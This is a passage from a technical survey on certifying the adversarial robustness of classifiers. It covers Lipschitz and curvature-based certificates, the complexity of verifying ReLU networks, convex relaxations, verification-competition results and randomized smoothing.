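F_η is an average of shifted copies of F, so its slope is also at most 1. Within the ball, F differs from its value at the center by at most η, so F_η differs from F by at most η. The certified radius at every training point is therefore at least R* − η. If η is a thousandth of R*, the radius shrinks by at most 0.1%. A small η makes the score bend sharply, because smoothing spreads a corner of F over a distance of only about 2η. Randomized smoothing also averages over nearby inputs, but it averages the labels of an arbitrary classifier under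 Gaussian noise.

In the one-dimensional example above, a differentiable score cannot certify the full radius R* from its slope alone. To certify a radius of 1 everywhere with slope 1, the score must be at least 1 at 0 and at most −1 at both −2 and 2. It must therefore fall at the full rate in both directions from 0, which produces a corner where the score is not differentiable.

The same obstacle arises in any dimension when a training point a has two closest opponents b₁ and b₂ in different directions. Let v₁ and v₂ be the unit vectors from a towards them. A 1-Lipschitz score that certifies R* at all three points must drop by 2R* over each distance of 2R*, so its slope at a is −1 along both v₁ and v₂. If the score had a gradient g at a, then g·v₁ = g·v₂ = −1. Since g has length at most 1, it would have to equal both −v₁ and −v₂, which is impossible because these vectors differ. For these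 data, slope-based certificates for differentiable scores can approach R* but not attain it.

Exact ties are common in discrete data but unusual among real-valued measurements. If the inputs are strings of d bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd, every string has d equally close nearest inputs with the opposite label, all in perpendicular directions.

Dropping the slope bound removes the obstacle. Let φ(s) = exp(−1/(1 − s²)) for s below 1 and zero from there on, which is an infinitely differentiable bump, and let

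B(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ·φ(‖x − xᵢ‖/R*),

with yᵢ = 1 for positive points and −1 for negative ones. Since balls of radius R* around opponents do not overlap, B has the right sign at every input closer than R* to a training point. Its robust radius is therefore at least R* at all of them, with derivatives of every order. But the slope no longer proves it. A bump is flat at its centre and at its edge, so it has to be steep in between. On the line above, the largest slope is about 0.80 and the peak is 0.37, and the Lipschitz certificate is only 0.46.

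### Bounding the curvature instead

A bound on how fast the gradient changes can replace the bound on the score's slope. Mathematicians write C^{1,1} for functions whose gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant, here called M. If F is such a function with gradient g at x, then moving by a distance t lowers a positive score by at most ‖g‖·t + ½M·t². Setting this equal to |F(x)| gives the certified radius

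(√(‖g‖² + 2M·|F(x)|) − ‖g‖) / M,

and the same formula holds for negative scores.

An extension theorem for C^{1,1} functions shows how small M can be. Given values yᵢ and gradients gᵢ at the training points, a function with these values and gradients and with constant M exists exactly when

yⱼ ≤ yᵢ + ½(gᵢ + gⱼ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + (M/4)·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(4M)

for all pairs. Wells proved this in 1973 and Le Gruyer gave a shorter proof in 2009. Whitney's older construction yields an M that may be too large by a factor that grows without limit as the dimension rises, which would make it useless for images. The Wells and Le Gruyer results have no such factor. Neither was fully constructive: *C^{1,ω} extension formulas for 1-jets on Hilbert spaces* (2019) notes that Wells's proof built the function only for finite sets, and that Le Gruyer's relied on Zorn's lemma, which asserts existence without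 a recipe. Azagra, Le Gruyer and Mudarra (2017), in *Explicit formulas for C^{1,1} and C^{1,ω}_conv extensions of 1-jets*, supplied a simple explicit formula with the best possible M.

If a classifier's scores at the training points are a and −a and all the gradients there are zero, the condition becomes 2a ≤ (M/4)·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² for opponents, and the closest pair gives M = 2a/R*². The certified radius at a training point is √(2a/M), which is exactly R*. A differentiable score can therefore certify the full radius even where a point has several closest opponents, because a zero gradient doesn't favor any direction.

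With points at −2, 0 and 2 on the line and a = 1, this score is 1 − x² for |x| ≤ 1 and (|x| − 2)² − 1 for 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 2. It is steepest at ±1, with a slope of magnitude 2, so the ordinary Lipschitz certificate would prove only half of R*. Its second derivative also jumps there, from −2 to 2 moving away from the origin. Any score with zero gradients at the three points and the smallest possible M must have this jump, because it has to curve as sharply as M allows, downwards until the midpoint and upwards after it.

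| Score on the line example (R* = 1) | Derivatives | Radius proved by slope | Radius proved by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the difference of distances | none at the training points | 1 | 1, nearest-neighbour geometry |
| The same, averaged over width η | all orders | at least 1 − η | – |
| Sum of bumps | all orders | 0.46 | 1, disjoint balls |
| C^{1,1} extension | first everywhere, no second at ±1 | 0.5 | 1, curvature |

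### Piecewise-linear networks

Most neural networks compute piecewise-linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and MinMax, which is common in Lipschitz-bounded networks, sorts numbers in pairs, so neither can produce a curve. Leino proves that the Lipschitz certificate therefore cannot be exact for every boundary such a network can produce.

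The counterexample is a classifier whose boundary has a right-angled corner. It answers 0 when both coordinates of the input are negative and 1 otherwise. Where both coordinates are positive, the inputs at distance r from the boundary form a quarter circle. The inputs whose Lipschitz-certified radius is exactly r form a level line of the score, and a piecewise-linear score has only polygonal level lines, so it cannot match the quarter circle. The simplest such score, max(x₁, x₂), has slope 1 and certifies radius r in that quadrant only if at least one coordinate is r or more. It therefore fails to certify radius r at (0.9r, 0.9r), which is 1.27r from the boundary.

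The loss grows quickly with the number of perpendicular faces that meet at the corner. Leino compares the cube of width r opposite the corner, none of which the simple score certifies, with the part of it that lies within r of the boundary. That part fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but, by the same formula, only 0.25% in ten, so nearly all of the ten-dimensional cube is robust but uncertified. Replacing the global Lipschitz constant with the exact local one around each input does not make the certificate exact.

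A boundary with more pieces can approximate a curve. Leino generated two-dimensional data around such a corner so that an optimal boundary needs only two hidden neurons, and trained MinMax networks to be certifiable at a radius of 0.5. Only the network with 200 hidden neurons, a hundred times the minimum, came close to a certified accuracy of 100%. Those with two and 20 tended to blunt the corner. The experiment is small, and it shows how many neurons were needed with training, while the best possible network may need fewer.

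The theorem also concerns whole regions of inputs, and a finite training set is less demanding. For each positive point xᵢ and negative point xⱼ, let vᵢⱼ be the unit vector from xᵢ to xⱼ, and define

F(x) = maxᵢ minⱼ (R* − vᵢⱼ·(x − xᵢ)).

This score is piecewise linear and has slope at most 1. It is at least R* at each positive point and at most −R* at each negative one, so it certifies a radius of R* on the whole training set. A piecewise linear classifier can therefore reach the limit. However, the formula uses one linear function for each pair of points from opposite classes, which is 25 million functions for two CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 images each.

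Leino also argues that training rewards a network for rounding its level lines only where this is needed to certify a training point. A test point near another corner may therefore go uncertified, even if the classifier is correct and robust there. As a remedy, Leino suggests activation functions that can produce curves while preserving the length of gradients.

### The cost of evaluating an extension

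The formulas above contain the training set, so evaluating them requires searching it. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) point out in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* that computing even the sign of the McShane–Whitney average requires an exact nearest-neighbour search, which in a general metric space takes time proportional to n. For CIFAR-10, that means comparing each new image with 50,000 stored ones, which involves comparing about 154 million pairs of numbers.

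An approximate search is faster if the data have low doubling dimension, which is the smallest k for which 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The method of Gottlieb and colleagues accepts any stored point whose distance from the input is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest, for ε below 1/32. After preprocessing, it evaluates an input in time 2^O(k)·log n + ε^(−O(k)), where O(k) means at most a constant times k. It approximates the largest extension U, capped at the positive label's score. The capped U depends only on the distance to the negative points, so the method can ignore the positive ones.

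Gottlieb and colleagues prove that the approximate score is off by at most 2ε on a scale where the labels are 1 and −1 and one unit corresponds to a distance of R*. The approximate classifier therefore has a radius of at least (1 − 2ε)·R* at every training point, which is 98% of the limit for ε = 0.01. At a new input with approximate score v, the certified radius is (|v| − 4ε)·R*, because the score can be off by 2ε at both the input and the perturbed input.

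The saving depends heavily on k. In Euclidean space the doubling dimension is proportional to the ordinary dimension, so the bound guarantees no saving for data that fill a space of 3,072 dimensions. Even with an exponent of 3, the term in ε is a million for ε = 0.01, more than the 50,000 comparisons of an exhaustive search. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) therefore adds a preprocessing step that reduces the dimension of data that are nearly low-dimensional. If that step is an orthogonal projection, it never lengthens a perturbation, so any radius certified after it also holds for the original input. But it may bring opponents closer together and so lower R*.

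Differentiable scores take more computation. The averaged score F_η is an integral over d dimensions that sampling can only estimate, although F(x) is already within η of it. The formula of Azagra and colleagues places a parabola over every training point, takes the lowest one at each input, adds ½M·‖x‖², forms the largest convex function that lies below the result, and subtracts ½M·‖x‖² again. Evaluating that convex function at a single input means solving an optimization problem that involves the entire training set.

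## Computing the exact radius of a trained network

Unlike a score built from distances to the training points, an ordinarily trained network does not come with a proof of its radius, so a program must compute the radius from the network's weights. For networks of ReLU units this is simple in principle. Each unit outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs, so it is either active (output z) or inactive (output zero). For a fixed choice of active units, the network is a linear function on a region with flat faces, and convex optimization finds the point in that region that is nearest to the original input and has a different label. The robust radius is the smallest distance from the original input to any of these points, over all regions.

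Exact computation is difficult because there can be so many regions. A network with m units can have up to 2^m patterns of activity, which is over a million for 20 units. The number of regions is smaller when the network has few inputs, because m units in one layer cut a d-dimensional input space into at most about m^d regions. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) used this bound to verify shallow networks in time polynomial in the number of neurons, with everything else held fixed. This approach is infeasible for images because d is too large.

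### From logic to networks

Katz et al. (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof reduces 3-SAT to verification. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

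The reduction turns a formula into a network. The version below follows a test set from the annual verification competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each input xᵢ lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not xᵢ" is 1 − xᵢ.

- For a clause whose three terms have values a, b and c, one unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true.
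- For each variable, two units compute max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), which equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. This penalty is zero only at 0 and 1.

Let S be the sum of all these terms. If some assignment satisfies the formula, S is 0 at the corresponding corner of the box. If none does, S is at least 1 throughout the box. In that case, some clause fails at the corner nearest to any input x, so that clause's unit outputs 1 there. Moving from the corner back to x lowers that output by at most the total change in the clause's three variables, and the penalties increase by at least as much.

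Suppose the sign of S − ½ decides the class. At the centre of the box, every xᵢ is ½ and the sign is positive. The box contains exactly the inputs within ℓ∞ distance ½ of the centre. The robust radius at the centre is therefore below ½ if the formula is satisfiable and above ½ otherwise, so a program that computed exact radii quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within any fixed factor on every network. Suppose a first layer is added that replaces every xᵢ below 0 with 0 and every xᵢ above 1 with 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, S is then at least 1 at every input and the radius is infinite. If the formula is satisfiable, the radius is still below ½. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the true radius could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified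 Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves a related result for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest label-changing perturbation in this norm within a factor of 0.99·ln N, where N is the number of neurons.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is hard even with two layers and a single output, for every set of allowed inputs that contains an open set. Shrinking the radius therefore does not remove the worst case. The hardness depends on the kink in the ReLU, since verification reduces to linear programming if every unit passes its input on unchanged, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function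 Problem* (2023), verifying networks with quantized arithmetic against specifications on individual bits is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE is believed to contain harder problems than NP.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how far above polynomial the running time must be. For sharper bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with v variables takes time at least 2^(cv) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time 2^O(v·log log v/√log v), multiplied by a polynomial. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). P ≠ NP remains open, so all the hardness results above still stand.

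At least two lower bounds for ReLU networks are now unproven. Froese and colleagues showed that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm could decide in time 2^o(m+d) whether a layer with m units and d inputs is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring points with two colours so that no listed triple has a single colour. Each triple translates into two 3-SAT clauses without new variables, so the new algorithm solves the colouring problem faster than they assumed possible. The bound on injectivity may still be true. Their theorem that injectivity is coNP-complete, meaning that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, does not use the hypothesis.

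*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the other bound, which concerns verification directly. The problem is to decide whether a network with ℓ layers and d inputs ever gives a positive output. An algorithm solves this in time N^((ℓ−1)d+O(1)), where N is the length of the network's description in bits. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could reduce the exponent to o((ℓ+d)²), even with an extra factor depending on ℓ and d. The algorithm is still valid, but there is no longer a proof that its exponent is close to the best possible.

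Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and that the new algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target T. Subset Sum can be written as a verification problem by replacing the clause units in the network above with two units that compute |Σ aᵢxᵢ − T|, where the aᵢ are positive whole numbers, and multiplying the penalties by the largest aᵢ. A verifier whose running time grew subexponentially with the number of neurons would therefore solve Subset Sum in subexponential time, which no known algorithm does.

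The refutation has no practical effect on verifiers either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in practical 3-SAT solvers.

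### Relaxations on a network with two neurons

Most verifiers begin with a relaxation, which replaces the set of values that the units can jointly take with a larger but simpler set. If every point in the larger set gives the right answer, the network is robust. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

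whose score is F = 1 − h₁ − h₂, with the sign deciding the class. At the origin F is 1. Depending on which units are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁. If both inputs stay between −r and r, the sum is at most 2r, and it equals 2r at (r, 0). The exact ℓ∞ radius is therefore ½.

*Interval bounds* track only the smallest and largest value of each unit. Both weighted sums lie between −2r and 2r, so each unit outputs at most 2r, and F is at least 1 − 4r. This certifies a radius of ¼, half the true one. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2r only at (r, r) and h₂ only at (r, −r), so no single input maximizes both.

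*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. For z between −2r and 2r, the graph of max(0, z) lies below the line that joins its endpoints, so h ≤ r + z/2. Adding the inequalities for h₁ and h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2r + x₁ ≤ 3r and a certified radius of ⅓. In deeper networks, bound propagation methods substitute such inequalities layer by layer from the output to the input.

*Semidefinite relaxation* uses products of variables. A ReLU output satisfies h² = h·z, so if u = h − z/2, then u² = z²/4. In the example, h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + u₁ + u₂. Since (u₁ + u₂)² ≤ 2(u₁² + u₂²) = x₁² + x₂², the sum u₁ + u₂ is at most √2·r. Therefore h₁ + h₂ ≤ (1 + √2)·r, which certifies a radius of 0.41. In general, the method replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, which enforces inequalities like (u₁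 + u₂)² ≤ 2(u₁² + u₂²).

The same calculations for the ℓ2 norm use x₁² + x₂² ≤ r².

| Method | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Exact radius | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The semidefinite bound is exact for the ℓ2 norm here because it can represent a disc directly, while the other two methods bound each unit over a separate interval.

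### What relaxations cannot prove

Interval bounds have limits that hold for any choice of weights. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points with different labels at distance 2, so that R* = 1. For every radius α below 1, it constructs a set of such points, with size proportional to 1/α, on which interval bounds cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α. It also proves that, for any network of any depth that classifies three points, interval bounds cannot prove some valid robustness requirement on those points.

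*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proves that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds on every box are nearly exact. This is consistent with every network failing some requirement, because the theorem the paper proves lets one fix the requirement first and then build a network to meet it, with more than one hidden layer if necessary. Applied to the score made from two ℓ∞ distances, the theorem gives ReLU networks that interval bounds certify on the whole training set at any ℓ∞ radius below R*. It does not show that training will find them.

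Linear relaxations that treat neurons one at a time also limit the radius that can be certified. In the example, the inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ r + z/2 describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single unit, so no method of this kind can certify more than ⅓. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best such relaxation exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This closed little of the gap between the radii that faster methods certified and the sizes of the perturbations that attacks found.

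Constraints on several neurons at once can overcome the barrier. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ r + x₁ holds at all four corners of the square. Because h₁ + h₂ is convex, the inequality also holds everywhere inside the square. This one joint inequality proves the exact radius of ½. Computing such inequalities for every group of neurons takes too long, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes selecting a few neurons heuristically and computing joint bounds only for those.

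For ℓ2 perturbations, the shape of the enclosing set matters more. The smallest box around a ball in d dimensions reaches √d times as far from the centre, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Semidefinite relaxations avoid this, but according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they require too much computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, while linear bounds scale to millions. Their 2025 method enclosed the possible values of each layer in an ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinates. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an untilted enclosure can be far too wide in the directions where the tilted ellipsoid is narrow.

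The new method keeps the tilted shape but replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with one that a graphics processor can evaluate quickly. This condition is stricter, so the bounds remain valid. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without control of their Lipschitz constants, the method raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

### How far complete verifiers reach

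A complete verifier removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If a relaxation is inconclusive, the verifier picks a unit that could be active or inactive and computes new bounds for each case. In the example, splitting only the first unit leaves the bound at 3r in the case where that unit is active. After splitting both units, every case is linear and the bound is exactly 2r. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases.

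In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, most of them with one graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case splitting and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the test sets, with average time limits where these varied.

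| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
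| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units undisturbed. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers multiply variables together, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer test set, had removed images that simple bounds could verify. Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has improved greatly. It originally took from seconds to days, and some problems never finished.

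The organizers also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them under a time limit averaging 100 seconds per network, so the worst-case hardness does not appear at this size. Finding a counterexample is usually quicker than proving that none exists. The tools that succeeded on sixteen problems with counterexamples from the fully connected test set in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) needed between 6 and 18 seconds.

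Programming errors can also invalidate a verifier's proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team had excluded images with known counterexamples from this test set, so it would rarely expose a false proof. On other test sets, ACT gave ten incorrect answers.

These times are for testing a single radius. Bisection takes about ten runs per image to narrow the initial range for the exact radius a thousandfold. At 100 seconds per run, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could take 116 days on one machine.

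Checking robustness at even a single radius can take too long. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the verifier timed out on 14.3%. The share of images on which the network is correct and robust therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

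At the usual test radius of 8/255, the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. The standard network trained for that radius had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, and the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of the images, so better proofs could raise the certified accuracy to at most 36.8%. Going higher requires a different classifier, and the data are separated well enough to allow every image a radius of 27/255.

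## The radius certified by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the existing classifier on each copy, and returns the majority answer. The new classifier's certified radius is computed from the vote, without analysing the network's weights, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

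Call the existing classifier f the base classifier. Let ε be Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each of the d input numbers. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f(x + ε) = c. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class with the largest p_c(x). Suppose that at x this is class A, with probability p_A, and that no other class has a probability above p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g answers A at every input closer to x than

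r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 and the same σ, the radius is 1.16.

### Proof from the worst base classifier

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. At a noisy input z, the density of the noise around x + δ divided by its density around x is

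exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Class A loses the most probability if f answers A where this ratio is smallest. That region is the half-space of inputs z with δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A), where the threshold makes its probability around x equal to p_A.

No other region with probability p_A around x has a lower probability around x + δ than the half-space. Any other such region leaves out part of the half-space and includes a part outside it that is equally probable around x. The ratio of the density around x + δ to the density around x is higher outside the half-space, so this exchange can only raise the region's probability around x + δ. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

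Under noise centered at x + δ, the half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), so A has at least that probability. The same argument with the largest ratios shows that any other class has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A therefore remains the most probable class as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, or equivalently ‖δ‖ < r.

### Proof from a slope bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. They proved that, for any base classifier and every class c, Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has slope at most 1/σ, so each score has slope at most 1 if the score of class c is σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)).

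To see why, take a unit vector u, write X = ε/σ, and let h(z) be 1 if f(z) = c and 0 otherwise. The slope of p_c in the direction u is the average of h(x + ε)·(X·u), divided by σ. For a given value of p_c, this average is largest when h is 1 exactly where X·u is largest, which is again a half-space. Its maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), where φ is the standard normal density. Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_c) in the direction u is at most 1/σ.

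As in the Lipschitz certificate, the answer cannot change within half the margin σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which gives r again.

Using Φ⁻¹ makes the certified radius much larger when the vote is nearly unanimous. The probability p_c has slope at most φ(0)/σ, or about 0.40/σ, so the difference between two probabilities can never certify a radius above 1.25σ. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so r grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

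### When the radius is tight

The radius r is the largest that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation δ longer than r, there is a base classifier that has these probabilities at x but whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. This base classifier returns A on the half-space from the proof and B on a half-space on the far side. Cohen and colleagues require only that p_A + p_B is at most 1 for this result.

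But for a particular base classifier, the smoothed classifier's robust radius may be much larger than r. Suppose the input is one number, σ = 1, and f outputs B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. The noisy input lands in that interval with probability at most 0.46, so g outputs A at every input and its robust radius is infinite. Yet at 0, p_A is only 0.54, so the certified radius is 0.1. Cohen and colleagues show that similar examples can make the certified radius arbitrarily small.

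### Certifying by sampling

For a neural network, p_A has no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent answer as A.
2. Run f on N = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the answers A.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound p on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

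The last step uses p_B ≤ 1 − p_A. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σ. Knowing that p_A is exactly 0.99 would give 2.33σ, so estimating p_A by sampling reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

Sampling reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is unanimous. If p_A were below α^(1/N), the chance that all N copies agree would be below α. Unanimity therefore shows only that p_A ≥ α^(1/N), with confidence 1 − α. No input can have a certified radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere. For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/N) is 0.99993 and the limit is 3.81σ.

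| Noisy copies N | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A ceiling of 5σ on the certified radius would take 24 million noisy copies of the input, and 6σ would take about 7 billion. Raising σ is easier, but more noise makes the base classifier less accurate.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, objects that a failure probability α of up to 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. But the ceiling on the certified radius depends on α only through ln(1/α)/N, where N is the number of copies. Although α can never reach zero, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same ceiling. With N fixed at 100,000, the same reduction in α lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

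The certificate also describes the exact majority vote g, but a deployed system votes over a finite number of noisy copies. An attacker can move an input almost to the certified radius, where A may have barely more than half the probability, and a vote over a few copies would often fail to identify the winner reliably. Cohen and colleagues have the system abstain when this happens. On unperturbed ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

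### Half-spaces, balls and the geometric limit

Let D be the robust radius of a base classifier f at an input x. How much of D remains after smoothing depends on the shape of the region around x.

If a plane separates the two classes, smoothing leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged and certifies the full distance to the boundary. For an input at distance D from the plane, the noise crosses the plane with probability Φ(−D/σ), so p_A = Φ(D/σ) and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is exactly D. Estimating p_A from samples reduces this radius only slightly if σ is large enough. With σ = D/2 and 100,000 noisy copies of the input, the certified radius is typically about 0.99·D.

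The opposite extreme is a base classifier that predicts A only inside a ball of radius D around x. Gaussian noise in d dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so σ must be below about D/√d for A to be the most likely prediction under noise. If the probabilities are known exactly, using such a small σ does not limit the certified radius. As σ shrinks, the chance that the noise is longer than D falls roughly like exp(−D²/(2σ²)), as the tail of a single normal variable does, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) tends to D.

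With sampling, the ceiling of 3.81σ makes such small values of σ useless. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is 55.4. p_A reaches the 0.99993 needed for the ceiling at σ = D/58.1, where the certified radius is

3.81·D/58.1 = 0.066·D,

or about a fifteenth of D. A smaller σ lowers the ceiling, and a larger σ lowers p_A too much. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of D. In general the shortfall grows in proportion to √d. More copies hardly help, since certifying even half of D at d = 3,072 would take more than 10^400 of them.

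Part of this loss comes from smoothing itself, and the rest comes from the proof. At σ = D/58.1, the smoothed classifier's true robust radius is about 0.30·D, because the noise pushes inputs near the edge of the ball out of it. Smoothing thus shrinks the radius by a factor of about 3.3, and the certified radius is smaller by a further factor of 4.6.

The ball is the worst case, because every region with robust radius D contains it. Nearest neighbour does far better at its training points. A noisy copy of a training point can be mislabelled only if it crosses the plane halfway between that point and a training point of another class, and all these planes are at least R* away. Each CIFAR-10 training image has 45,000 training images of other classes, so a noisy copy is mislabelled with probability at most 45,000·Φ(−R*/σ). At σ = R*/6.6 this is below one in a million, and all 100,000 copies agree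 with a probability of at least 90%. The certified radius is then 3.81/6.6, or 58%, of R*, which is 0.81 for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. This calculation does not depend on the dimension. If the probabilities are known exactly, the certified radius tends to R* as σ shrinks.

### Other norms and the number of dimensions

In d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, and for p above 2 an ℓp radius of r/d^(1/2−1/p). On CIFAR-10, even an ℓ2 radius of R* converts to less than the usual ℓ∞ test radius of 8/255, so Gaussian smoothing cannot certify that test radius on every training image through this conversion. Several groups proved that no other kind of noise can avoid the factor of √d if the certificate uses only the vote.

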